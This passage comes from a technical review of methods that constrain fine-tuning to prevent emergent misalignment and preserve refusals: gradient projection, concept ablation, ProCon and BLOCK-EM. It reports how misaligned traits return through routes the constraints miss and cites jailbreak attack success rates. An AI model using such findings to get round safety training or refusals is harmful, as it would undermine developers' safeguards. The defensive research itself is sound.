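The composition argument can explain why the filter failed. The filter kept the updates from writing along $U$, and every matrix that didn't write to the stream stayed frozen. If activity along $U$ grew anyway, the original weights must have produced the increase from changed inputs, as $M$ did in the example. Measuring the filtered model's activations along $U$ would test this explanation directly.

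Nadaf also ran the opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient inside $U$. Misalignment reached 11.5%, and the model answered finance questions in the trained manner only 51% of the time. Writing along these directions can therefore produce some of the trait, but training can also produce the trait without them.

The activation projection experiment, which prevented the misalignment, trained seven types of matrix in each layer, while the gradient projection experiment trained only two. This difference probably doesn't explain why gradient projection failed. Training five more types would give the fine-tune more ways to avoid the constraint, and the two experiments reached similar rates of misalignment without constraints. It is less clear whether activation projection would work as well if only the two writing matrices could change. Running both constraints on the same adapter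 would test this.

### Did the edits use the wrong directions?

Nadaf also tried to remove the trait after training. One edit subtracted the part of the weight changes that lay along the persona directions in three published misaligned models. That part made up only 0.3% of the total change, little more than the 0.23% of a matrix's squared size that a random 12-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space would hold on average. Subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. Where it had a measurable effect, it hurt the narrow task more.

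In another edit, Nadaf tried to separate being misaligned from being able to portray a villain. Nadaf estimated a direction for each, removed from the first whatever it shared with the second, and projected the remainder out of the original model's writing matrices. If the two were separable, the preference for misaligned answers should have fallen more than the ability to portray villains. The preference fell by 0.23 and the ability by 0.46, although the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. In a third edit, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the writing matrices, but the trait was as easy to induce again as before.

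Nadaf's explanation is that all three edits used the wrong basis for the weights. They used the directions along which the persona shows up in the activations, on the assumption that weight updates write it along the same directions. That assumption is exact for what the edited matrices add at those layers, but it ignores every other route by which the network can produce the same activations. This is the mistake of blocking $v$ when $M^\top v$ needed to be blocked.

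Nadaf looked for more suitable directions in the weight changes of the three published misaligned models. The "write core" consists of the eight strongest output directions shared by those changes, taken over layers 12 to 35. Nadaf then barred a new fine-tune from writing into the core and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question, averaged over many questions. The constraint moved the margin by -0.541, compared with -0.149 for the same constraint on a random subspace.

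The choice of directions made some difference, but the evidence is thin. The p-value is 0.033 if each answer pair counts separately and 0.052 if pairs for the same question count together. The share of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, for which a similar margin dropped from 9.31 to 3.50. With the random constraint, that margin was 9.56.

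I would not read these results as showing that the right basis would have solved the problem.

The constraint cut the update's overlap with the core to roughly chance level, but most of the misalignment formed anyway, presumably through other directions. The core may also include directions that any advice-giving fine-tune would use, since all three models used to build it were misaligned and Nadaf did not build a comparison core from harmless fine-tunes. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by editing the write core after training, or by computing the gradient of the misalignment measure with respect to the weights, which would be the real network's counterpart of $M^\top v$.

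Work on refusals provides better evidence that the basis can matter. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task, after which attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety lowered this to 34.0%, and freezing half of the weights lowered it to 18.4%. They then rewrote each matrix in a basis made from the eigenvectors of its input activations on harmful prompts. Freezing only 10% of the coefficients in this basis lowered the attack success rate to 14.7%.

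This method is related to the null-space constraint. Freezing one of the new coefficients fixes how one output coordinate responds to one direction in the input. The result makes the wrong-basis explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Nadaf's failed edits involved output directions and a different trait.

### Looking for a safety subspace

A weight constraint would be most useful if some set of directions affected safety and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five open Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026).

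They started from the difference between a base model's weights and those of its aligned version, $\Delta_A=W_A-W_0$. Defences such as Safe LoRA derive their protected directions from differences like this one. For each matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues took the $k$ strongest output directions of the difference as the columns of $U_k$, with $P_k=U_kU_k^\top$. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and split the new update in two:

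$$\Delta W=P_k\,\Delta W+(I-P_k)\,\Delta W .$$

Keeping only the first part shows what the alignment directions carry, while keeping only the second shows whether removing them makes the model safer. One fine-tune used 20,000 maths problems and another used 4,000 harmful answers. The controls repeated the projections with the same number of randomly chosen directions. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 on AdvBench, and accuracy on GSM8K measured usefulness.

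The alignment directions did not contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update, or a larger share of either than random directions did. But the part they contained affected behaviour more than the part in random directions. In Llama-3.2 1B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harm score from 2.80 to 4.07. Keeping only the part of the update in the top quarter of directions gave 3.29 for alignment directions and 3.05 for random ones. Maths fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13% to 36%, and keeping the same fraction of directions gave 21% for alignment directions and 17% for random ones. In both cases the alignment directions preserved about twice as much of the effect as random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to changes in these directions, whether harmful or useful.

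The pattern is less even in Llama-2 7B, where the top quarter of alignment directions preserved 36% of the increase in harm and 40% of the accuracy gain, compared with 10% and 30% for random directions. The alignment directions may therefore be somewhat more specific to safety in that model, although the underlying accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested projection as a defence by training on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removing the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, while accuracy fell faster. They also tried the projections on single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, about every third layer, and none of these projections separated safety from learning the task.

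Finally, they measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. The harmful update overlapped most with the maths update, which is evidence against safety having its own subspace. If it did, harmful training and alignment should both change that subspace, in opposite ways, and their updates should overlap strongly. The overlap with maths is also a reason for caution about Nadaf's write core, since directions shared by several harmful fine-tunes may be common to harmless ones too.

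These tests cover subspaces made from the largest weight changes, so they could miss a small safety-specific component among the weaker ones. The activation comparison could also miss a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions along which activations vary most, and sometimes found more overlap between maths and harmful prompts than between two sets of harmful prompts. But two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still differ by a consistent shift along one of them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone.

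### Why gradient projection can still preserve refusals

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (January 2026) presents a method that appears to do what these results suggest is difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems mixed with 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 97.4% of harmful requests. With the paper's gradient projection, it complied with none, and its maths accuracy was 84.7% instead of 84.9%.

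Its single safety example pairs the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" with a refusal. Like the gradient surgery described earlier, the method acts only at steps where the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. It then arranges both gradients as matrices, finds the strongest output directions $U_k$ of the safety gradient in each block of weights, and removes them from the task gradient:

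$$G\;\leftarrow\;G_{\text{task}}-U_kU_k^\top G_{\text{task}} .$$

About ten directions per block are enough to capture most of the safety gradient. In Llama, the top ten contain 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient, so removing them leaves most of the task gradient intact.

Both this method and Nadaf's filter project gradients, but Nadaf's filter removes a fixed direction taken from the activations, while this method removes the direction of a safety gradient. That gradient is computed from the loss on the model's output back through every later layer, so it reflects how those layers transform a change. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient of the later $v$-coordinate with respect to the first layer's output is $M^\top v$, which is the direction that needed blocking. Recomputing the gradient at every step also keeps it up to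 date as the weights change.

This also limits how far the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues extend. They tested fixed subspaces taken from completed training runs and applied the projection after fine-tuning. Their results are good evidence against that kind of defence, but a projection applied during training can work without a permanent safety subspace, because it only requires identifying which changes would weaken refusals at the current weights.

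The guarantee is correspondingly local. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the paper bounds the increase in the safety loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ at each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_t)\le\frac{L_s\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_t\rVert^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the projected gradient and $L_s$ limits how quickly the safety gradient can change. The bound covers only the loss on the safety example. It also assumes that the projection removes the whole safety gradient, whereas the top ten directions leave out about 15% of it in Llama.

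The experiments also depart from the theorem by using AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1,2)$ and the projected task gradient is $(2,-1)$. Their inner product is zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. Adam's first step reduces the task gradient to roughly its signs, $(1,-1)$. The inner product is then $-1$, so the step raises the safety loss. The good results are therefore supported more by the experiments than by the theorem.

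The main test used HEx-PHI, a set of direct harmful requests. These are worded differently from the safety example, but both are requests the model should refuse. After training on 100 harmful examples alone, Llama complied with 95.5% of the HEx-PHI requests without the projection and 1.9% with it, compared with 1.5% for the original model. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 98.5% without the projection, 24.0% with it and 23.6% for the original model.

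The projection's protection extends beyond the wording of one example. The paper also ran a harder test with jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or add text designed to defeat a refusal. After fine-tuning on code, role-play prompts succeeded against Llama 37.0% of the time without the projection and 0.6% with it. DRA, an attack that hides a request and has the model reconstruct it, succeeded 100% of the time without the projection and 17.6% with it.

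A likely reason is that different refusals depend on similar changes to the weights. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also finds that gradients from different safety examples point in nearly the same directions. Since the examples all end in refusals, this may reflect how the model produces a refusal more than anything general about safety. However, in the January paper, an example from one category of harm, such as illegal activity, protected refusals in that category well but did not always fully protect refusals in the others. Generic examples worked across all the categories tested.

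Some fine-tuned models became safer than the originals. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after projected training on maths. The method leaves a training step unchanged when the task and safety gradients agree, and the paper attributes such improvements to these steps. The model may also have started refusing more harmless requests, which the maths and general-knowledge tests might not reveal.

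None of these tests measures emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on reckless financial advice might leave it just as likely to refuse requests for ways to bypass safety checks. In that case the two gradients would not conflict, and the method would leave the training step unchanged.

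## When is an activation constraint checked only on training data enough?

Nadaf's gradient filter blocked direct writes into the persona subspace but no other route. An activation constraint acts on the residual stream, so at the layers it covers, it restricts movement along the trait direction regardless of which weights caused it. But training computes the constraint only on training inputs. It tends to hold on other inputs when the model can learn the task without the trait and movement along that direction never lowers the training loss.

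### A constraint that fails by construction

Let $v$ be the trait direction and $s$ some feature of the input, such as how strongly a prompt reads as a request for personal advice. Suppose fine-tuning changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta h = 5\,\max(0,\,s-1)\,v,$$

and every training input has $s$ at most 1. The measured change is then exactly 0 on all the training data, and so is any penalty computed from it. At $s=3$ the change along $v$ is 10. A million more training examples with $s$ below 1 would not reveal the problem.

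So an activation constraint checked only on training data guarantees nothing about inputs with $s$ above 1. But fine-tuning may not build such a gate. Suppose a feed-forward unit in the original model computes $\max(0,s-1)$, and one column of an output matrix determines what the unit writes to the residual stream. The gradient for that column is proportional to the unit's activity, which is zero on every training input, so plain gradient descent on the full matrix never changes the column and this gate doesn't form.

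LoRA is a little different. Its update is $BA$, and $A$ usually starts with random entries, so once $B$ moves, the update also affects units that were silent throughout training. An exact constraint takes care of this for a single adapter. If the adapter must write nothing along $v$ on any training activation $x$, then

$$v^\top BAx = c\cdot(Ax)=0,\qquad c=B^\top v .$$

The vector $c$ has $r$ entries. At rank 8, if the constraint holds exactly on eight training activations with linearly independent $Ax$, then $c=0$ and the adapter writes nothing along $v$ on any input. If training only makes the penalty small, a small $c$ remains, and the adapter's output along $v$ grows with the size of the new activation.

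The original network's nonlinear units are a more likely source of gates. Suppose the pretrained model already adds $5\max(0,s-1)$ along $v$, and fine-tuning doubles $s$ because that helps with the task. On the training inputs, $s$ was at most 0.5 and is now at most 1, so the $v$-component doesn't change and the constraint detects nothing. On a new input, $s$ goes from 1.5 to 3 and the $v$-component rises from 2.5 to 10, even though nothing in the training loss rewarded that rise.

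Uniform training data can also make a constraint hold only on prompts that resemble the training prompts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a post on generalization experiments, argues that consistent patterns such as a fixed system prompt or particular formatting tokens can make a model learn a behaviour conditionally. To see how this could happen with a constraint, let the change along $v$ be $a+bc$, where $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains some cue and 0 otherwise, and suppose every training prompt contains the cue. If earlier fine-tuning has raised $a$ to 2 and left $b$ at 0, and the developer then adds the penalty $(a+b)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ equally and stops at $a=1$, $b=-1$. The trait component is then 0 on the training data but still 1 on prompts without the cue.

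If the developer had imposed $a+b=0$ from the first step, both numbers would have stayed at zero, because they started there and received equal gradients. At least in this small model, preventing movement along a direction is safer than correcting it afterwards.

### Projecting a concept out during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) works by preventing a network from using unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) first find directions that represent these concepts, using either principal component analysis (which extracts the directions of greatest variation) or a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, each forward pass projects these directions out of the activations, and the optimizer updates the weights as usual. Evaluation then uses an ordinary forward pass,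 without the ablation.

The trait may not come back when the projection is removed, because the projection also changes the gradient. If later layers receive $(I-vv^\top)h$, the loss doesn't depend on the component of $h$ along $v$, so the gradient flowing back to earlier layers has no component along $v$ either.

The two-coordinate network from the last section shows the difference from Nadaf's gradient filter. There, $M$ carried a change along $u$ into $v$. If $g_v$ and $g_u$ are the gradients of the loss at the later layer, the gradient at the first layer's output is

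$$M^\top\begin{pmatrix}g_v\\g_u\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}g_v\\g_v+g_u\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient filter deletes the first entry. The second entry still includes $g_v$, so training still rewards writing along $u$ to move $v$ later. Projecting $v$ out of the later layer's activations sets $g_v$ to zero and leaves $(0,g_u)$. The network may still learn to write along $u$ for other reasons, which would move $v$ as a side effect, but moving $v$ would no longer lower the loss.

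Casademunt and colleagues applied CAFT to three tasks. On one of them, emergent misalignment, it cut misaligned responses tenfold without reducing performance on the training distribution. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the tenfold figure is for insecure code on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with directions from principal components, and the reduction on Mistral-Small-24B was about sixfold. Some misalignment therefore remains in both models.

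CAFT also requires the developer to identify which directions to remove. Nadaf points out that these directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one, so the developer has to produce a misaligned model first. CAFT would not remove a trait that the first fine-tuned model didn't display or that nobody recognized among the candidate directions.

Removing a concept can also remove information the task needs. To avoid this, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes intervening on the weight gradients instead, so that the model can still use the concept but stops learning to rely on its accidental correlation with the answers. The method identifies a direction for this intervention from the LoRA weight update, without labels.

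### When the task has another solution

Drake and Eberstadt tested the same idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. They removed one persona direction from a band of late layers on every training pass, then evaluated the model without the ablation. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction of matched norm instead. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. They used one training seed for each condition.

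They conclude that the narrow skill survived. This is true relative to the random control, but their unconstrained model wrote insecure code 27.8% of the time in a neighbouring experiment. If both experiments scored code the same way, even a random ablation greatly weakened the skill the model was supposed to learn.

They attribute the success to the persona being a shortcut. They shifted the original model's activations along the persona direction and measured the slope of the training loss. It was -0.52 on insecure code, -0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving toward the persona made insecure code easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the slope on insecure code was only -0.004, because the model had learned to write the code without relying on the persona.

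The effect of LoRA rank fits this account. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, and full fine-tuning gave 0.3%. Over the same ranks, the rate of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. With more capacity the model seems to find a narrow solution, and a projection that blocks the persona pushes a low-rank adapter towards the same solution. The rank comparison used one seed, and the 7B and 14B models did not show this pattern, since their misalignment was low at every rank.

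The results differ for bad medical advice, where even full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers, so extra capacity did not lead to a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt then tried to push a 7B model away from the persona while training it on this data. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds, while pushing it along random directions of the same norm gave 15.5 to 19.4%.

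This intervention was steering, which subtracts a fixed amount of the direction rather than removing the activation's whole component along it. If the model is trained with $h-cv$ in place of $h$, but performs the task better with the original amount of $v$, the weights can learn to add $cv$ back. That addition remains when the steering is switched off, so the model ends up further along $v$ than it began. Drake and Eberstadt propose this kind of compensation, and note that an established method does the reverse, adding the trait direction during training to reduce the pressure on the weights to learn it.

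This kind of compensation doesn't work against a projection, which deletes anything the weights add along $v$ at that layer. The steering result is therefore weak support for Drake and Eberstadt's broader warning that removing the persona direction can backfire on openly harmful data. They didn't try projection on the medical data, but Nadaf tried it on openly harmful financial advice, and misalignment disappeared.

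### Nadaf's projection and its cost

Nadaf projected the same persona directions, up to four per layer, out of the residual stream at every token on every training pass, then removed the projection before evaluation. Across three seeds and 2,100 answers, 0.0% were judged misaligned, compared with 27.7% after training without the projection and 27.5% after training with a random subspace of equal rank projected out. The projection also reduced the number of prompt groups with misaligned answers from 58 of 83 to none and raised the coherence score from 85.9 to 96.3.

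The result survived several changes to the experiment:

| Variant | Misaligned without projection | Misaligned with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, one epoch | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Financial advice, two epochs | 25.3% | 0.024% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Financial advice, with the overlap with the model's assistant direction first taken out of the subspace | 27.7% | 0.0% |

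The second epoch matters because misalignment came back at that stage under BLOCK-EM, a penalty on selected SAE latents. The subspace may partly encode being an assistant, since its average cosine with a known assistant direction is 0.565. In the last variant, Nadaf therefore removed the shared part from the subspace before projecting, and the result didn't change.

This constraint suppressed misalignment more completely than any other activation constraint described here. But the model also stopped giving reckless financial advice, the behaviour the fine-tune was meant to teach. Adherence to this narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0, although Nadaf had set a limit in advance of a drop of at most 5 percentage points.

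The adherence score is a poor guide to what the model learned. Like the misalignment score, it is based on alignment ratings, but it uses a threshold of 50 instead of 30 and finance questions instead of unrelated ones. Anything that raises alignment ratings on all questions will push it to zero. For the same reason, it means little that a harmless fine-tune kept an adherence of 1.000 under the projection.

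A simpler possibility is that the projection kept the model from learning much during fine-tuning. Nadaf argues that a weakly trained model would be incoherent or become misaligned late in training, whereas this one was coherent and free of misalignment at every checkpoint. But the original model is also coherent and gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, so a model that fine-tuning had barely changed would give the same results. Comparing the loss on the financial training data with and without the projection would help show whether it prevented learning.

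Removing the persona subspace disturbs the model more than the random control does. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space hold about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace holds much more. Nadaf didn't test a random subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace, or whether the projected model could still portray a bad character on request.

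If the projection did let the model learn, the model may have lost the narrow behaviour because reckless financial advice is an instance of the broad trait. A model kept from using the trait has little left to learn from that data. Writing insecure code is easier to separate from a malicious persona, which may be why models trained with CAFT could still learn it. A training-time projection is therefore best suited to tasks that the model can do well without the trait.

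Nadaf also applied the projection to an already misaligned model as it generated answers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace made no difference. This projection was active on the evaluation prompts, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain why it did worse than one used during training and then switched off. The result seems to depend on whether the constraint was active while the weights were changing. Once training has made a model misaligned, the misalignment may be able to affect the output through routes outside the subspace. Nadaf also made a model misaligned by adding a single steering direction, which doesn't train such routes. In that model, the same projection removed all the misalignment across 2,800 answers.

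### Holding a projection fixed

A softer constraint lets the model keep using a direction and penalizes changes along it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of constraint to a refusal direction. At layer $l$, the direction $r^{(l)}$ is the difference between the mean last-token activations on malicious and harmless prompts, scaled to length one.

They then re-estimated this direction at successive checkpoints while three chat models trained for ten epochs on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and computed each estimate's cosine with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. Drift grew with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers, though it was also considerable in the late layers.

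Their method, ProCon, records how far each training example's activations lie along the refusal direction before training and penalizes departures from that value. With $x_{j,t}^{(l)}$ for the activation at output token $j$ and training step $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{l}\sum_j\left|r^{(l)}\cdot x_{j,t}^{(l)}-r^{(l)}\cdot x_{j,0}^{(l)}\right| .$$

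The penalty covers every layer. On Llama-2 7B, the average attack success rate was 61.2% with no penalty, 48.3% with a penalty on only the last layer, and 28.8% with a penalty on all layers. On Llama-3 8B, the all-layer penalty reduced the rate much less, from 71.3% to 62.7%.

A weakness of the rule is that a model can satisfy it exactly while its refusal direction rotates. Suppose harmless prompts average $(0,0)$ and malicious ones $(2,0)$, so the refusal direction is $(1,0)$. If fine-tuning moves only the malicious average, to $(2,2)$, both averages keep their projections on the old direction. But the direction estimated from the new averages is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, whose cosine with the old one is only 0.71.

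Another problem is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains few or no harmful prompts. Their average activation could move from $(2,0)$ to $(0.5,0)$, close to that of harmless prompts, and the penalty would not reflect the shift. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes this kind of damage, in which harmful prompts move away from the region that triggers refusal, from damage in which the region itself changes.

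The old direction can still be useful after drift. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can change the layer at which the refusal direction appears. In a Llama-2 model trained on medical data, injecting the original model's direction at the new layer cut the success score of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, from 31 to 4.

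Du and colleagues explain the weakness of narrow data through Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in its weights. Along the refusal direction they write it as

$$\mathcal{I}_r(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\kappa(z)\,\big(r^\top\nabla_\theta m_\theta(s)\big)^2\right],$$

where $m_\theta(s)$ is the hidden state for example $s$, $z$ is its projection on $r$, and $\kappa(z)$ is a sensitivity factor that comes from the network's activation function. Harmless prompts all lie on one side of the refusal direction. Du and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ is small there, so the constraint gets little grip on the weights, and that data from both sides would make it stronger.

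The argument is more a heuristic than a derivation, because the gradient of ProCon's penalty depends on how the projection responds to the weights, and $\kappa$ doesn't appear in it as a separate factor. Missing coverage is a simpler explanation for the same outcome, since a penalty can't constrain activations on malicious prompts if the training data contains none.

Under both accounts, malicious prompts should help, and Du and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 safety examples to the roughly 16,700 examples already in the training set. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. "Constant" means a light penalty throughout training. "Warm-up" means a penalty about ten times stronger in the first epochs, then fine-tuning with no penalty.

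| Fine-tune | Original model | No penalty | No penalty + safety data | Constant | Constant + safety data | Warm-up | Warm-up + safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 35.3 | 28.8 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2 7B, with 100 attack examples | 6.1 | 67.1 | 46.4 | 56.0 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | not reported | 62.7 | 12.5 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | not reported | 36.3 | 21.2 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

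The clearest evidence that the data strengthens the constraint is in the row with attack examples, which teach the model to comply with malicious requests. The safety examples alone lowered the success rate by 20.6 percentage points and the constant penalty alone by 11.1, but together they lowered it by 45.5, well over the sum of the two. On Llama-3, the safety data lowered the rate even more, from 62.7% to 12.5%. It is unclear how much of that drop came through the penalty, because the same examples also lowered the rate from 31.4% to 11.0% under SWAT, another method, which doesn't constrain the refusal direction.

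The success rate counts an attack as failed whenever the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, so the safety examples may have lowered it partly by teaching the models to use such phrases. For the warm-up version on Llama-2, the safety examples cut the success rate from 20.5% to 12.9%, but a GPT-4o judge's average harmfulness score rose slightly, from 1.39 to 1.44 on a scale of 1 to 5.

In the warm-up experiments, the strong penalty was gone by the end of training, yet it protected refusals better than a light one that stayed on throughout. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up made little consistent difference. These results fit the observation that most drift happens early, and Nadaf's finding that a constraint can keep its effect after it is removed if it was present when the damage would have formed. The warm-up length has to suit the model, though. Four epochs were enough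 for the Llama models, while Qwen2 needed about sixteen. With the safety data, each needed about half as many.

A few hundred or a thousand examples can fill this gap because the trait is failure to refuse, so the developer knows that malicious prompts are missing and can easily collect them. Broad misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions on any subject, so it is much less obvious which thousand prompts would cover it.

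### Constraining tokens that every prompt shares

Every new input to a chat model shares some tokens with the training inputs, because each conversation is placed in a fixed template with the same markers around the user's message and often the same system prompt. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (June 2026) regularizes tokens that all prompts share, so the tokens regularized in training also appear in later inputs.

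How closely activations in training match those on other inputs depends on the token's position. In a standard language model, the activation at a token depends only on that token and those before it. Tokens before the user's message therefore have identical activations in every conversation that begins with the same tokens. If a constraint holds at those positions in training, it also holds there in every such conversation, because no input feature varies that could make the network behave differently.

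The marker that opens the assistant's turn is also the same token every time, but it comes after the user's message, so its activation depends on what the user wrote. Regularizing it on coding prompts directly constrains only its activations after coding prompts. Its activations after a medical question may be similar, since the marker has a similar function in both cases, but this has to be measured.

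A trait can also enter at tokens other than the shared ones. Later tokens attend to the shared tokens, so a fine-tune could plausibly spread a trait by changing the information they supply, and regularizing them would limit this. But regularizing them would not stop the adapter from shifting activations along the trait direction at the user's words or at the tokens of the answer. Deploying the model with a different system prompt also changes the context of every token that follows, including those the constraint held fixed.

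## How can a trait return while the constraint is still in force?

A constraint that contains a trait during the first epoch of training may fail later, even if the model keeps satisfying it. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) documents this with a method that penalizes a few internal features that can cause emergent misalignment. The method removed most of the misalignment in the first epoch, but the misalignment returned with further training while the penalty stayed close to zero.

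### How BLOCK-EM chooses what to block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made a misaligned version by fine-tuning it for one epoch on incorrect financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder released by Goodfire, which describes each activation at the output of layer 20 (of 32) using about 131,000 latents. They narrowed these down to 20 using 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues had assembled to bring out misalignment.

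They began by comparing each latent's average activity in the original and misaligned models, and kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. Many of these changes could be side effects of learning about finance, so the next step tested whether each latent could change behaviour. For latent $k$, with unit direction $\hat d_k$, they added a multiple of that direction to the residual stream at every token:

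$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s\,\hat d_k .$$

Here $s$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, about 14.9, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They pushed the original model in the direction associated with misalignment and the misaligned model in the opposite direction. For the last step, they kept up to 40 latents from each group, choosing those that did the most to cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

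A strong enough push in almost any direction makes a model incoherent, which can look like a reduction in misalignment. So for each latent, they found the strongest push that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They ranked the latents by how much misalignment each removed at that strength and used the top 20 as the blocked set.

During a new fine-tune, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. Let $z_{t,k}$ be the activity of latent $k$ at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $z^0_{t,k}$ its activity in the frozen copy. The set $K^+$ contains the blocked latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that fall. The penalty is

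$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_{t,k}-z^0_{t,k})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z^0_{t,k}-z_{t,k})^2\Big],$$

and training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$. The penalty is one-sided, so a latent in $K^+$ can fall freely but pays for rising above its original level. If raising it by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the task loss by $g\delta$, the two terms balance at $\delta=g/2\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore leaves a smaller rise, though never exactly zero.

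The average covers only the tokens of the training answers, not the users' questions in the training data or any other kind of conversation.

### What it achieved in one epoch

For the main tests, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 5,900 examples and evaluated the models on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two judge models graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if its severity was 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The resulting misalignment rates are therefore not directly comparable with rates based on the thresholds that Betley's group used.

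Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate fell to 21% at $\lambda=10^3$ and 2.8% at $\lambda=10^5$, the strongest setting, where 12% of answers were incoherent. Incoherence can't explain most of that 37-point drop. In a variant that froze layers 21 to 32, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3%, and few answers were incoherent, about as many as without the penalty.

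Penalizing the latents found with financial advice also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law, careers, education and cars, or on vulnerable code. With a penalty of $\lambda=13{,}000$, the reduction averaged 93% across these six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the rate at which the models gave the bad answers they had been trained to give fell by only 4.14% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, again greatly reducing misalignment.

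Several controls support the choice of latents. Penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. Swapping some latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also made the penalty much less effective, so it matters which way each latent moves. As the set grew from 1 latent to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13, but the three latents added just before the drop did little when penalized alone. The trait therefore seems to depend on many directions together.

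Nadaf's projection had removed the reckless financial advice along with the misalignment. BLOCK-EM mostly preserved the narrow behaviour, which is closer to what a developer wants. But this also means the model was still learning to give bad advice, through whatever parts of the network the penalty did not constrain.

### Misalignment after more epochs

In longer runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the penalty on and used a constant learning rate. Misalignment rose gradually over the epochs, even at high penalty strengths. With $\lambda=3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs.

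A small model shows how this can happen without the constraint ever being broken. Let $a$ be the activity of the blocked latents and $b$ some other change in the network that has a weaker effect on the same behaviour. Suppose the task loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-a-0.2\,b)^2,$$

so training tries to bring $a+0.2b$ to 1. Without a constraint, gradient descent mostly raises $a$, and the sum reaches 99% of its target by time 5. If the constraint holds $a$ at zero, only $b$ can grow, and its contribution is

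$$0.2\,b=1-e^{-0.04t}.$$

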